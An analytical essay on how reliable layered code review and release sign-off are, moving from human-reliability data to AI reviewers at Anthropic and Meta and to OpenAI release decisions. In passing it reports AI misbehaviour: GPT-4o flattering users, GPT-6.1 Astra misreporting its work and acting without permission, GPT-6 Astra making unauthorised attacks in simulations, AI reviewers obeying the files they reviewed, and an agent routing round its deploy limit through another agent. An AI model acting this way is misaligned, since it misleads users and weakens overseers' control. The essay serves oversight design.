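The formulas were designed for errors much rarer than those of code reviewers. If two people each make a mistake 0.3% of the time and are independent, both will fail about 9 times in a million. Low dependence raises that to about 160 times in a million. But if each reviewer misses 60% of faults, low or moderate dependence barely changes how often both miss the same fault. An auditor of code review can therefore focus on whether dependence is high or complete.

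High dependence is a sensible default for two members of one team who read the same pull request. Swain and Guttmann say that dependence grows when two tasks are close in time and place, and when the people doing them are similar in training, status and responsibility. They advise analysts who are unsure to pick the higher level of dependence. They assume high dependence between people who check the same routine work one after another, and give no credit for anyone after the second checker. They argue that later checkers don't expect to find anything and may see the job as "make-work".

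A 1969 experiment they cite, by Harris and Chaney, allows a rough test of that choice. Experienced inspectors at an electronics plant found 45% of defects in a first inspection and about another 15% in each of the next two.

| Inspections | Found in the experiment | Predicted with no dependence | Predicted with high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Two | about 60% | 70% | 57% |
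| Three | about 75% | 83% | 67% |

The results of the second inspection fit high dependence well. The third inspection found more than high dependence would predict, but the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and took it as a challenge. Even so, inspections after the third found much less, and those after the sixth found essentially nothing.

If reviewers each miss 60% of faults, three of them would together catch between 52% and 62%. The total would be 52% if the third reviewer catches nothing new, and 62% if the third misses 80% of the faults the first two missed. Both figures are well below the 78% expected if the reviewers missed faults independently.

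In 2021 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published a newer model of dependence. Like older models, it accounts for what two tasks have in common, but it also accounts for how the first failure changes the situation in which the next person acts. In code review, for example, when one reviewer misses a fault and approves the change, the next reviewer can see that somebody has already found the change acceptable.

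### Leaving it to the other reviewer

The formulas keep N fixed, but a reviewer who knows somebody else will also check may read less carefully. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people feel less obliged to act because others could, and social loafing when they put less effort into shared work.

In Darley and Latané's (1968) classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility, students in separate rooms talked over an intercom and heard another participant apparently have a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The share fell to 62% among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31% among those who thought four others were.

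These percentages are for each listener, but the victim needs only one person to act. If two people each have a 62% chance of helping and decide separately, the chance that at least one helps is 86%. For five people at 31% each, it is 84%. Extra listeners would have left the victim about as safe as before, because each person's lower willingness to help offset the benefit of having more people. The samples were small, though, with only 13 students each in the conditions with the most and the fewest listeners.

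Later work has corrected the popular version of this finding. The experiment was a response to the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 neighbours supposedly watched without doing anything. Researchers who checked the records found no evidence for that story. Philpot and others (2020) studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and that help was more likely when more people were present. However, people on a street can see whether anybody else is helping, while a reviewer can see that a colleague has approved a change but not whether the colleague read it.

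Karau and Williams (1993) combined 78 studies of social loafing and found that people generally put less effort into collective tasks than into individual ones. The effect was smaller when others could evaluate each person's contribution and when the task mattered to the person doing it. People who expected their partners to perform badly did not loaf. Sign-off meets some of these conditions, since each approval carries a name. But the log records only that a reviewer signed, so it gives little protection against loafing until someone finds a fault.

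The task in an experiment by Cymek (2018) is closer to an approver's work. Participants monitored an automated system for failures, either alone or with a second person doing the same. Those with a partner checked the system less often, and pairs did not clearly find more failures than people working alone.

Meta has tested a related effect in its own code review. Rigby and others (2023) suspected that changes waited too long when a whole team was asked to review them, because each member could leave the review to the rest. In a randomised trial with about 12,500 code authors, the software also assigned one recommended person by name, and reviews happened much sooner. The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether the named reviewers found more faults. It also didn't test two compulsory signatures, where both reviewers must approve a change but either can still rely on the other to read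 it.

Swain and Guttmann called it a misconception that a worker who expects a check becomes so careless that the plant would be safer without one, and they knew of no such case in the kind of work they covered. That is plausible for their setting. If the checker catches 90% of errors, the worker would have to make ten times as many errors to cancel out the benefit.

It takes much less loafing to cancel the benefit of a second code reviewer. Suppose two reviewers, with high dependence between them, would each catch 40% of faults when working alone. If knowing about each other lowers each one's catch rate to 30%, the pair catches about 40%, the same as one reviewer working alone. Nobody has measured how much reviewers slacken when a second signature becomes compulsory, but a drop of a quarter, as in this example, seems plausible.

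### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to measure directly what a second person adds. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) describes a classic trial in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked the drug and 2.12 when two did. That is 29% fewer errors, or one avoided for roughly every 1,160 doses. The researchers who ran the trial doubted that such a small difference was clinically important.

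If the first nurse made the same number of errors in both arrangements, the second nurse caught about 29% of them, much less than the 90% that Swain and Guttmann credit to an ordinary check with a written list. But the 29% comes from a single trial, which can't separate what the second nurse caught from any change in how carefully the first one worked.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* (Machado, Henrique and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies comparing the two had not defined an independent check or examined whether nurses carried one out, so they tested a rule requiring two nurses rather than the effect of two independent judgements.

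Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched nurses at the Australian children's hospital where only 1.0% of the required double-checks were independent. Where the check was mandatory, they found no significant association between double-checking and medication errors, as Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life but can be critical* (2024) also reports. This is evidence against primed checks, since the first nurse had primed the second in almost all cases. The observers saw only about 36 independent checks, too few to show how well those work.

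When nurses chose to double-check a drug that didn't require it, errors were less common. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help has a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. But nurses who ask for help may also be more careful in general.

Machado and colleagues report a larger benefit in two intensive care units in Rio de Janeiro. Nurses had missed at least one antibiotic dose on 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions (4%), compared with 27 of the 192 that were not double-checked (14%). They describe this as preventing 30% of omissions, but a ratio of 0.30 means 70% fewer. The comparison is also weak because the researchers counted a dose as missed if nobody had recorded giving it, and a prescription as double-checked if a nurse had stamped it. Nurses who keep better records would do better on both measures even if double-checking caught no errors.

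Nurses believe strongly in double-checking but know its weaknesses. Schwappach and colleagues surveyed 274 cancer nurses at three Swiss hospitals. While 86% agreed that a second check can intercept one person's errors, 45% said that two people sometimes make the same mistake during a check. Thirty percent said some colleagues relied too much on the second person, and 15% admitted to sometimes doing so themselves. Schwappach and colleagues also mention a study of nurses who had to give up double-checking. Those nurses opposed the change beforehand, but 18 months later they welcomed it and said that checking alone made them feel more accountable. These opinions are weak evidence about error rates, but they fit the idea that the first nurse makes less effort when a second nurse will check, which offsets some of the second check's benefit.

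### Two mistakes at Citigroup

Complete dependence cost Citigroup a great deal of money. In August 2020, its subsidiary Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. To do this, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and redirect the principal to an internal account. The bank's software required them to fill in three fields to keep the principal from leaving the bank, but a contractor filled in only one.

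Two more people, another contractor and a Citibank manager, then approved the transaction. According to the court that later heard the case, all three believed that the one field was enough. Citibank sent the lenders almost $900 million. Some lenders returned the money, but others refused, and it took Citibank two years of litigation to win a ruling that they had to repay about $500 million.

The approvers had thought about the payment before signing. The manager's approval mentioned that the principal would go to the internal account, so the manager had considered the right danger but drawn the wrong conclusion. A fourth approver with the same understanding of the software would presumably have signed too. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount, and everyone expected the interest to leave. Under the bank's written instructions, all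 three fields were necessary, so one person checking the form against those instructions would have been more useful than any number of approvers relying on memory.

Citigroup's other mistake was larger but did less harm. In April 2024, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, the Financial Times reported in February 2025. An employee had used a rarely needed backup screen whose amount field was prefilled with fifteen zeros, and had not deleted them. A second employee approved the payment. About 90 minutes after it went through, a third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances, and Citigroup reversed the credit before any money left the bank.

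That third person doesn't count towards the catch rate, because the credit had already taken effect. But the case suggests that a third person can catch an error a second missed by looking at different information. The first two employees looked at a payment form, where the error appeared as a string of zeros, while the third looked at balances, where it produced an impossible total.

### Reviewers who look for different things

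The handbook's formulas cover only cases where a miss by the first person raises the chance of a miss by the second or leaves it unchanged. Swain and Guttmann acknowledge that a first miss can also make a second less likely, for instance when two people are rivals or when a checker takes extra care with a novice's work, but they consider this rare in nuclear plants. A company can create this effect in code review by choosing reviewers with different knowledge.

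Suppose half of a company's faults are security flaws and half are mistakes in reward functions. A security specialist finds 80% of the first kind and none of the second, and a specialist in reinforcement learning does the reverse. Each finds 40% of all faults, like the reviewers in the earlier examples. These are the results for different pairs, if the reviewers work separately:

| Pair | Share of all faults caught |
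|---|---|
| Two security specialists | 48% |
| Two reviewers who are fully independent | 64% |
| One specialist of each kind | 80% |

Real specialists overlap more than this, and each can catch at least some of the faults the other would catch. Still, who the second reviewer is can matter more than whether there is one. Seniority is a poor basis for choosing that person if the senior candidate reads the same summary as the first reviewer and learned the job in the same team.

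Reviewers who look at different material can help as much as reviewers who know different things. A second engineer who rereads the changed lines of a reward function will probably miss a chain-of-thought leak that starts in another file. Someone who opens ten recent grader inputs, without having read the author's explanation, needs no special expertise to notice the model's reasoning in them.

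## What changes when an AI system is one of the reviewers

At an AI company, one of the reviewers is now often a model. It can read far more of the surrounding code than a colleague with 12 minutes, and it doesn't get tired. But it may be the same model that wrote the change, and the person who reviews the change next may look less carefully.

### Who reads Anthropic's code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*).

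Anthropic's deputy security chief, Clinton, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that the company reserves human review for "regulated or truly critical code". Some codebases always require a person's approval. In others, the automated process can approve a change by itself, and people later check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Anthropic also lets teams approve the security of their own projects if Claude rates the launch as low-risk.

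By October 2026, Claude was writing about 90% of the code for Claude Code. The developer paddo (2026) summarises the Claude Code team's review process in *Claude Reviewing Claude*. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate pass checks security. A classifier then decides how many people, if any, must approve the change. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that the team wants to spend as little human time on review as it can without increasing reverts or incidents.

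A model's approval counts as an automatic check rather than a sign-off, so a change that no person approves lowers coverage. The whole chain may still catch more faults if the model finds some that a hurried person would have missed.

The revert rate gives some reason for optimism. Between June and September, the team more than doubled the number of changes it merged, and the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have grown, since twice as many changes at 60% of the old rate would mean 20% more reverts. As with the company that doubled its output, reverts are also a poor measure of subtle faults.

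The people who do approve changes may also know less about the code than they used to. The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of its code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

### A third of the bugs behind past incidents

Anthropic also tested its AI reviewer on old code and concluded that, if the tool had reviewed every change at the time, it would have caught about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on its chatbot website, claude.ai.

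Every bug in this test had already got past the tests and reviews of the time, so the result measures what the AI reviewer adds to those checks. It already allows for any tendency to miss the same faults they did, but it doesn't measure how good the old checks were. Suppose 60 bugs got through and the AI reviewer would have caught 20 of them. The test result would be a third, however many other bugs the old checks had stopped. If they had stopped another 40, the AI reviewer would raise the overall catch rate from 40% to 60%. If they had stopped another 240, it would raise the rate from 80% to 87%.

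The test can't show that the AI reviewer could replace people, because it left out the faults that people had stopped. It also assumes that an engineer would have read the warning and acted on it. Clinton writes that Anthropic's review agents can look up past incidents. If the reviewer could look up the ones it was being tested on, the test would have been too easy. Anthropic's engineers wrote the code behind those incidents, and a model may be better at finding their mistakes than its own.

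The figure is even weaker evidence about training faults, because it comes from incidents on claude.ai, which are failures that somebody noticed in a running product. A reward function that teaches a model to switch off tests doesn't cause an outage, and neither did the chain-of-thought leak that affected the training of three Claude models.

### RADAR, Meta's way of skipping human review

Meta has published figures on what happens when low-risk changes skip human review. Its system, RADAR, is the subject of a paper by Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*. A typical change goes through these steps:

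1. Fixed rules exclude some changes altogether, such as those to open-source code or to systems covered by financial reporting law.
2. A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident and ranks it against other changes. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. For most AI-generated changes the limit is the safest 20%. For some automated tasks with a good record, which includes no incidents in the past 60 days, it is the safest 50%.
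3. A language model reads the code and sorts each part into safe categories, such as removing unused code, or risky ones, such as a possible logic error. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that everything is safe. A single sign of risk sends the change to a person.
4. Changes that pass can merge. Automated ones wait for a set time first, so that a person can still object. For changes written by people, the default is to merge now and have a colleague review later, but stricter checks can waive the later review too.

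RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. It recently approved about 60% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't report what share of all changes at Meta that is. Changes that RADAR reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often.

This result may partly reflect which changes RADAR reviews, since it is supposed to pick ones that were unlikely to cause trouble anyway. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk score flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 90% cause 40% of the incidents, so their incident rate is about a fourteenth of the rate for flagged changes, whoever reviews them. RADAR's further filters would widen the gap. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign changes at random and that the comparison is not a causal estimate.

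A footnote is better evidence that little was lost. Experts at Meta examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is Meta's own judgement, and it covers only faults that somebody noticed.

Letting some changes skip human review can be worthwhile if the score reliably identifies low-risk changes. If 40% of changes skip human review but contain only 5% of the faults, the share of faulty changes that people review falls by just five percentage points, and reviewers have much more time for the rest. But Meta's score predicts production incidents, so a small edit to a reward function would probably be scored as low-risk. Meta already requires human review for automated tasks with words such as "test" in their names, because it wants people to oversee changes to its test infrastructure. An AI company would need a similar rule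 for reward functions, graders and training data.

### The case for replacing human inspection

Some researchers think mandatory human review should end for most code. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and spreading knowledge, faster and at lower cost. Besides the changed lines that a person reads, an agent can read the full files, the tests and the history of each function, and then try out a fix. It also works with the same care at any time of the day or week.

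Monperrus considers human review of AI-written code a dead end. Such code can contain errors that nobody can see by reading it, so people approve it because it looks right and the tests pass. The review queue also grows faster than the number of reviewers. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and that share stays the same while the number of faults that only a person would catch shrinks. Monperrus therefore argues that an independent agent should review the code, and that people should step in when agents are unsure or a change is risky.

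Reviews of an agent's requests to run commands provide some support for this. Anthropic reports that an automated check caught more dangerous commands in its testing than manual review did. But the earlier test showed that people are very bad at reviewing these requests.

The paper presents no new data. Much of its evidence comes from benchmarks in which an agent fixes a bug that somebody has already described, whereas a reviewer has to find the bug. It cites the 2015 Microsoft paper, which predates coding agents, for the claim that people rubber-stamp AI-written code, but reviewers at the company that doubled its output commented slightly more on AI-written changes than on others. The argument about queues is stronger, because reviewers at that company did approve more and more changes without comment.

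Monperrus's proposal is less radical than its title suggests. It would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new kinds of architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be accountable. A company could reasonably treat every change to a reward function as high-risk.

### What AI reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues also tested whether AI reviewers of agent instruction files raise the same concerns as human reviewers. They collected concerns that people had raised in real projects and dropped those that proved wrong. Then they gave three AI reviewers 446 of the original pull requests, along with the full codebase as it was at the time. They counted a concern as found only if the AI's review raised the same point in the same direction.

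OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) found 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns raised by human reviewers, Claude Code found 3.2%, and OpenAI's Codex found 1.3%. Together, the three found 6.9%. They did worst on concerns about whether a rule should exist, and they found none of the 38 cases where a file referred to something made up. About a third of the concerns were that something was missing, and the best AI reviewer found 4% of those.

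Yang and colleagues measured how much AI reviewers agreed with the people who happened to review each change, so their result does not show that AI reviewers miss 96% of faults. They did not test how many of the same concerns a second person would raise. That number could also be low, because people have different ideas about what a file should include. The AI reviewers got no credit for valid problems that the people had missed, and newer models have since outperformed the ones they ran on.

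Still, many of the missed concerns mattered. Where the outcome was known, authors acted on 71% of the concerns that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one found. The tools do much better on ordinary code. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark on which single tools find 20% to 32% of the problems, and another on which the best tool finds 73% to 77%. AI review therefore seems weakest where tests can't help either, as with system prompts.

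AI reviewers are also weak at checking instruction files, because coding agents load such files as instructions for themselves. In several cases, the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to be checking. A careless sentence in a system prompt could influence an AI reviewer in the same way.

Adding an AI reviewer also doesn't necessarily save people work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) used GitHub's 2025 launch of its AI reviewer, Copilot Reviewer, as a natural experiment in 3,937 open-source projects. It compared 689 maintainers (the people who decide what a project accepts) who began using the tool with others who had not. Those who used it handled about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. When Copilot reviewed pull requests, those from people merged slightly faster and those from bots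 merged more slowly.

These figures measure workload and speed, not whether more faults got through. The comment count may also include Copilot's own comments, in which case it doesn't show that people read more closely. Monperrus could fairly reply that Xu and colleagues studied the arrangement his paper rejects, in which AI reviews the code and a person still has to decide. But that means a company can't keep every human approval and also count on AI review to free up its reviewers.

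### When the reviewer resembles the author

At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code and also reviews it. If a model misunderstands how a library works, a second copy will probably misunderstand it too, because both have had identical training. Human reviewers' mistakes are also dependent, but less so, because colleagues have had different experiences.

paddo looked for this effect in a personal log. A second model had reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed, and it found a serious bug in 29 of them. The result is striking, but it comes from one developer, who may have asked for a second opinion mainly on difficult changes. The log also lacks the most useful comparison, which is how many of the 29 bugs Claude would have found on a second try. Models give different answers from one run to the next, so a repeat review can find something new without a change of model.

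Using a different company's model as a reviewer doesn't guarantee that its mistakes will be independent. On one Java project, Codex and Claude Code both told the author to change a correct version number to the same wrong one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the most accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies.

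In the first benchmark that Yang and colleagues cite for ordinary code, single tools found at least 20% of the problems. If they missed problems independently, four tools together should have found at least 59%. Four tools combined found 41.5%, probably in part because some problems are hard for all of them.

### Checking less after a machine has checked

People tend to rely too much on a machine that is usually right, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 people search images of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half received boards that a robot had already inspected and marked. The robot was fairly reliable but missed five defects. People working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.3, about a fifth fewer.

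Both groups searched almost all of the boards' surface, took their time and said they had tried hard. The people who worked with the robot seem to have looked at the defects without noticing them. If the same happens in code review, a log of how long each approver had a file open would not show it. The study was small, though, and no one was going to use the boards its participants inspected.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano et al., 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment in which 29 experienced developers reviewed programs with or without an AI-written review to start from. Those who had one concentrated on the code it flagged instead of searching elsewhere. They reported more minor problems but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. The AI reviews came from a model that is now old. A better one would flag more of the real problems, but people might also trust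 it more.

The example below shows how this affects the combined catch rate. It assumes that a person finds a fifth fewer faults after an AI review, as in the circuit-board experiment, and that the person and the AI otherwise miss faults independently. The 3% starting rate is close to the results for instruction files, and the other starting rates are invented.

| | Familiar coding bug | Fault that AI rarely finds |
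|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 50% | 20% |
| AI alone | 50% | 3% |
| Both, if the person is as careful as before | 75% | 22% |
| Both, if the person finds a fifth fewer | 70% | 19% |

The AI reviewer is well worth having for familiar bugs, even if people review less carefully because of it. But when it rarely finds a certain kind of fault, the AI and the person together can catch slightly fewer of those faults than the person did alone. In this example, the AI reviewer has to find about 5% of such faults to make up for the person's reduced attention. A company that measures only the total number of bugs caught would see an improvement, and could miss that its reviewers were catching fewer of the faults it most needs people to find.

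### Making the misses less alike

The easiest way to limit automation bias is to have the person review the change before seeing the AI's comments. This takes longer, so a company might do it only for reward functions, system prompts and other changes where AI review is weak or untested. Telling the approver which questions the AI reviewer handles badly, such as whether anything is missing, may also help.

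A sensible start is to use a different model for the AI reviewer than the one that wrote the code, and to withhold the author's conversation and explanation from it. The Claude Code team already has an agent review each change in a fresh context, which at least keeps it from following the author's reasoning. Clinton's claim that Anthropic's review agents, each with a narrow task, "do not share biases and blindspots" is too strong if they all run on Claude. A narrow task can make a model look for something it would otherwise have ignored, much as a prompt about security helped human reviewers, but it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks.

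Giving an AI reviewer different evidence probably helps more than using a different model. The reviewer can run the code, open files outside the change, or read what a grader received during a trial run. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a project in which its AI reviewer looked at code next to the change and found an old bug that was silently wiping stored encryption keys. Such reviews cost $15 to $25 each on average, which is cheap for a reward function but adds up over thousands of small edits.

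The agents also have to be unable to do each other's work. Clinton describes a Claude agent at Anthropic that could investigate incidents but not deploy fixes. After a model upgrade, it asked another Claude agent, which could write code, to push the fix. A human review gate stopped the change.

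## Whether a signer who sees a problem stops the change

Acting, the last factor in the catch rate, is the share of noticed faults for which the approver stops the change. An approver may hesitate because stopping a change can mean annoying a colleague, missing a launch date or being wrong in front of senior people. The 90% used for acting in the first worked example was an invented number.

AI companies have not published a real measurement of how often a signer who sees a problem stops the change. The closest measurement comes from Yang and colleagues' study of agent instruction files. Where the outcome was known, the people editing the files acted on roughly 70% of the concerns that human reviewers raised. But these were easy edits to text files, and ignoring a concern can be the right choice. Reviewers of ordinary code can also comment on a problem and still approve the change, which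 leaves the decision to the person who wrote it.

### Reasons to sign anyway

The evidence of a problem is often ambiguous. If a reward function gives points for failed tests, an approver can point to the line of code responsible. But an approver who only suspects that a model could cheat the function has to persuade someone else, and may not be sure themselves.

Delay also causes definite problems that somebody will soon complain about, while any harm from the fault is uncertain and may fall on other people. The pressure to approve is probably greatest at the last signature, because by then the company has paid for the training and perhaps announced a release date. Some signers also gain from approval through a bonus or shares in the company.

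Finally, a signer who sees a problem may not act on it if the author is more senior. In a 1966 experiment by the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues, a caller posing as a doctor told 22 hospital nurses to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug, twice the maximum daily dose on the label. All but one of the nurses were about to give it when an observer stopped them. About half of those who obeyed said later that they had noticed the discrepancy.

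Rank and Jacobson (1977) got nearly the opposite result with a drug that nurses knew well. Only 2 of 18 nurses were ready to give the overdose. These nurses could also talk to colleagues, which Hofling's nurses could not easily do. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they suggest that a junior person can block a harmful order when they know the subject and have someone to ask.

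### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented release decision of this kind is OpenAI's approval of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company approved the update, which made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

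The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the company had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour:

- Its automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used for launch decisions measured sycophancy.
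- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

OpenAI then had to decide whether to hold back the update based on the testers' impressions alone. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

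The software developer Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and user trials over the testers. That is fair, but it makes the testers' warning sound clearer than it was. They noticed that something was off but didn't say what, so the case is partly a failure to identify the problem. OpenAI also hasn't said how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

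A vague warning can justify a delay even if such warnings are usually wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 updates have a serious fault in their behaviour. The testers feel uneasy about 8 of these, but also about 27 of the 90 good ones, so only 23% of their warnings are correct. If a closer look would find the fault, holding back all 35 updates is worthwhile as long as a faulty launch does more than about 4.4 times as much harm as a delay. It might well do that much harm in a product with hundreds of millions of users.

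The user trial was also a poor reason to dismiss the testers' concerns. It measured what people liked, and a flattering model is likely to do well on that measure. The new reward signal used user ratings too, so the trial was likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced.

The safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI used measures of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to stop a launch. A signer who wanted to stop this update therefore had to argue for an exception. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trials look good.

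### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra days or weeks before its planned launch, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

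| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Formal tests | Generally good, with none for sycophancy | Worse than the predecessor on honesty and on staying within the task |
| People's concerns | Some testers felt the model was slightly off | Researchers raised specific safety concerns |
| Rule on bad behaviour | Mostly tracked, rarely grounds for blocking | Grounds for blocking, by OpenAI's promise of May 2025 |
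| Decision | Released, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

The signers in 2026 had a much easier case to make. They could name the fault, show it in test results, and use the previous model as a standard for comparison.

OpenAI had also tightened its rules that summer. After an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and raised its alignment thresholds, among other measures. According to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use of that model and similar ones.

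The evidence and the rules both changed from one case to the other, so comparing the two cases can't show which mattered more. A better test of the new rules would be another launch where the scores look good and only the testers are uneasy.

OpenAI had commercial reasons not to stop GPT-6.1 Astra, which makes the decision more impressive. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that OpenAI scrapped the model just before its annual developer event, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had described OpenAI pausing work while Anthropic insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

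Jackson nevertheless calls it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI made the decision, because the company profits from having the best model and its competitors may be less careful. He wants governments to be able to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. An outside body would not share in the company's profit, but it would still depend on the company for much of its information.

Jackson also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A worse result than the previous model's is therefore a useful warning sign, but matching that model doesn't show that a new one is safe.

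### David Robinson's criticism

Five days after the cancellation, David Robinson explained in the Atlantic why he had left OpenAI. He had helped write its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of its most advanced models. He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He thinks OpenAI relies too heavily on releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards when problems emerge. He wants precautions closer to those of nuclear power and aviation, including "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning", quoted in Chen's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (2026).

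An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary.

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra supports the company's reply, but it doesn't resolve Robinson's complaint about pace. A company can stop a model that fails a test and still leave too little time to find faults that nobody has a test for. Robinson's opinion deserves weight because his job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepared its launches, but it is one person's opinion and doesn't measure how often signers ignored a known problem.

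### The night before the Challenger launch

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger shows that people who identify the right danger can still be overruled in a formal approval process. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA. The forecast for the next morning was unusually cold, and the engineers feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints, letting hot gas escape. Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far.

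NASA managers challenged the evidence, and Thiokol's staff left the call to discuss it privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. A senior executive then said management had to decide, and told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The four managers present did not poll the engineers and voted to launch. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, said he refused to sign it, so another vice president signed instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next day, killing all seven people on board.

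The evidence had looked ambiguous because the worst leak of hot gas had happened on the coldest flight, but another had happened on a warm one. The people on the call compared only flights with O-ring damage. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage. It found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. This better comparison required only records of earlier flights.

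Boisjoly testified that the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe to launch, when normally they had to prove that it was safe. Ambiguous evidence therefore counted in favour of going ahead. In the same way, when OpenAI made its decision about GPT-4o, the testers' unease had to outweigh good scores that did not measure the fault.

NASA also had a formal block on launches because of earlier O-ring damage, but the manager responsible for the boosters had waived it for each flight since the summer of 1985. An auditor who checked only which rules existed would have counted the block, even though it no longer stopped launches.

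The officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it or that its engineers still disagreed. An approval form that shows only the final recommendation can leave the last signer similarly unaware of objections. A company can avoid this by sending that signer the dissenting opinions unedited, much as OpenAI now plans to do with its dissent reports on training runs.

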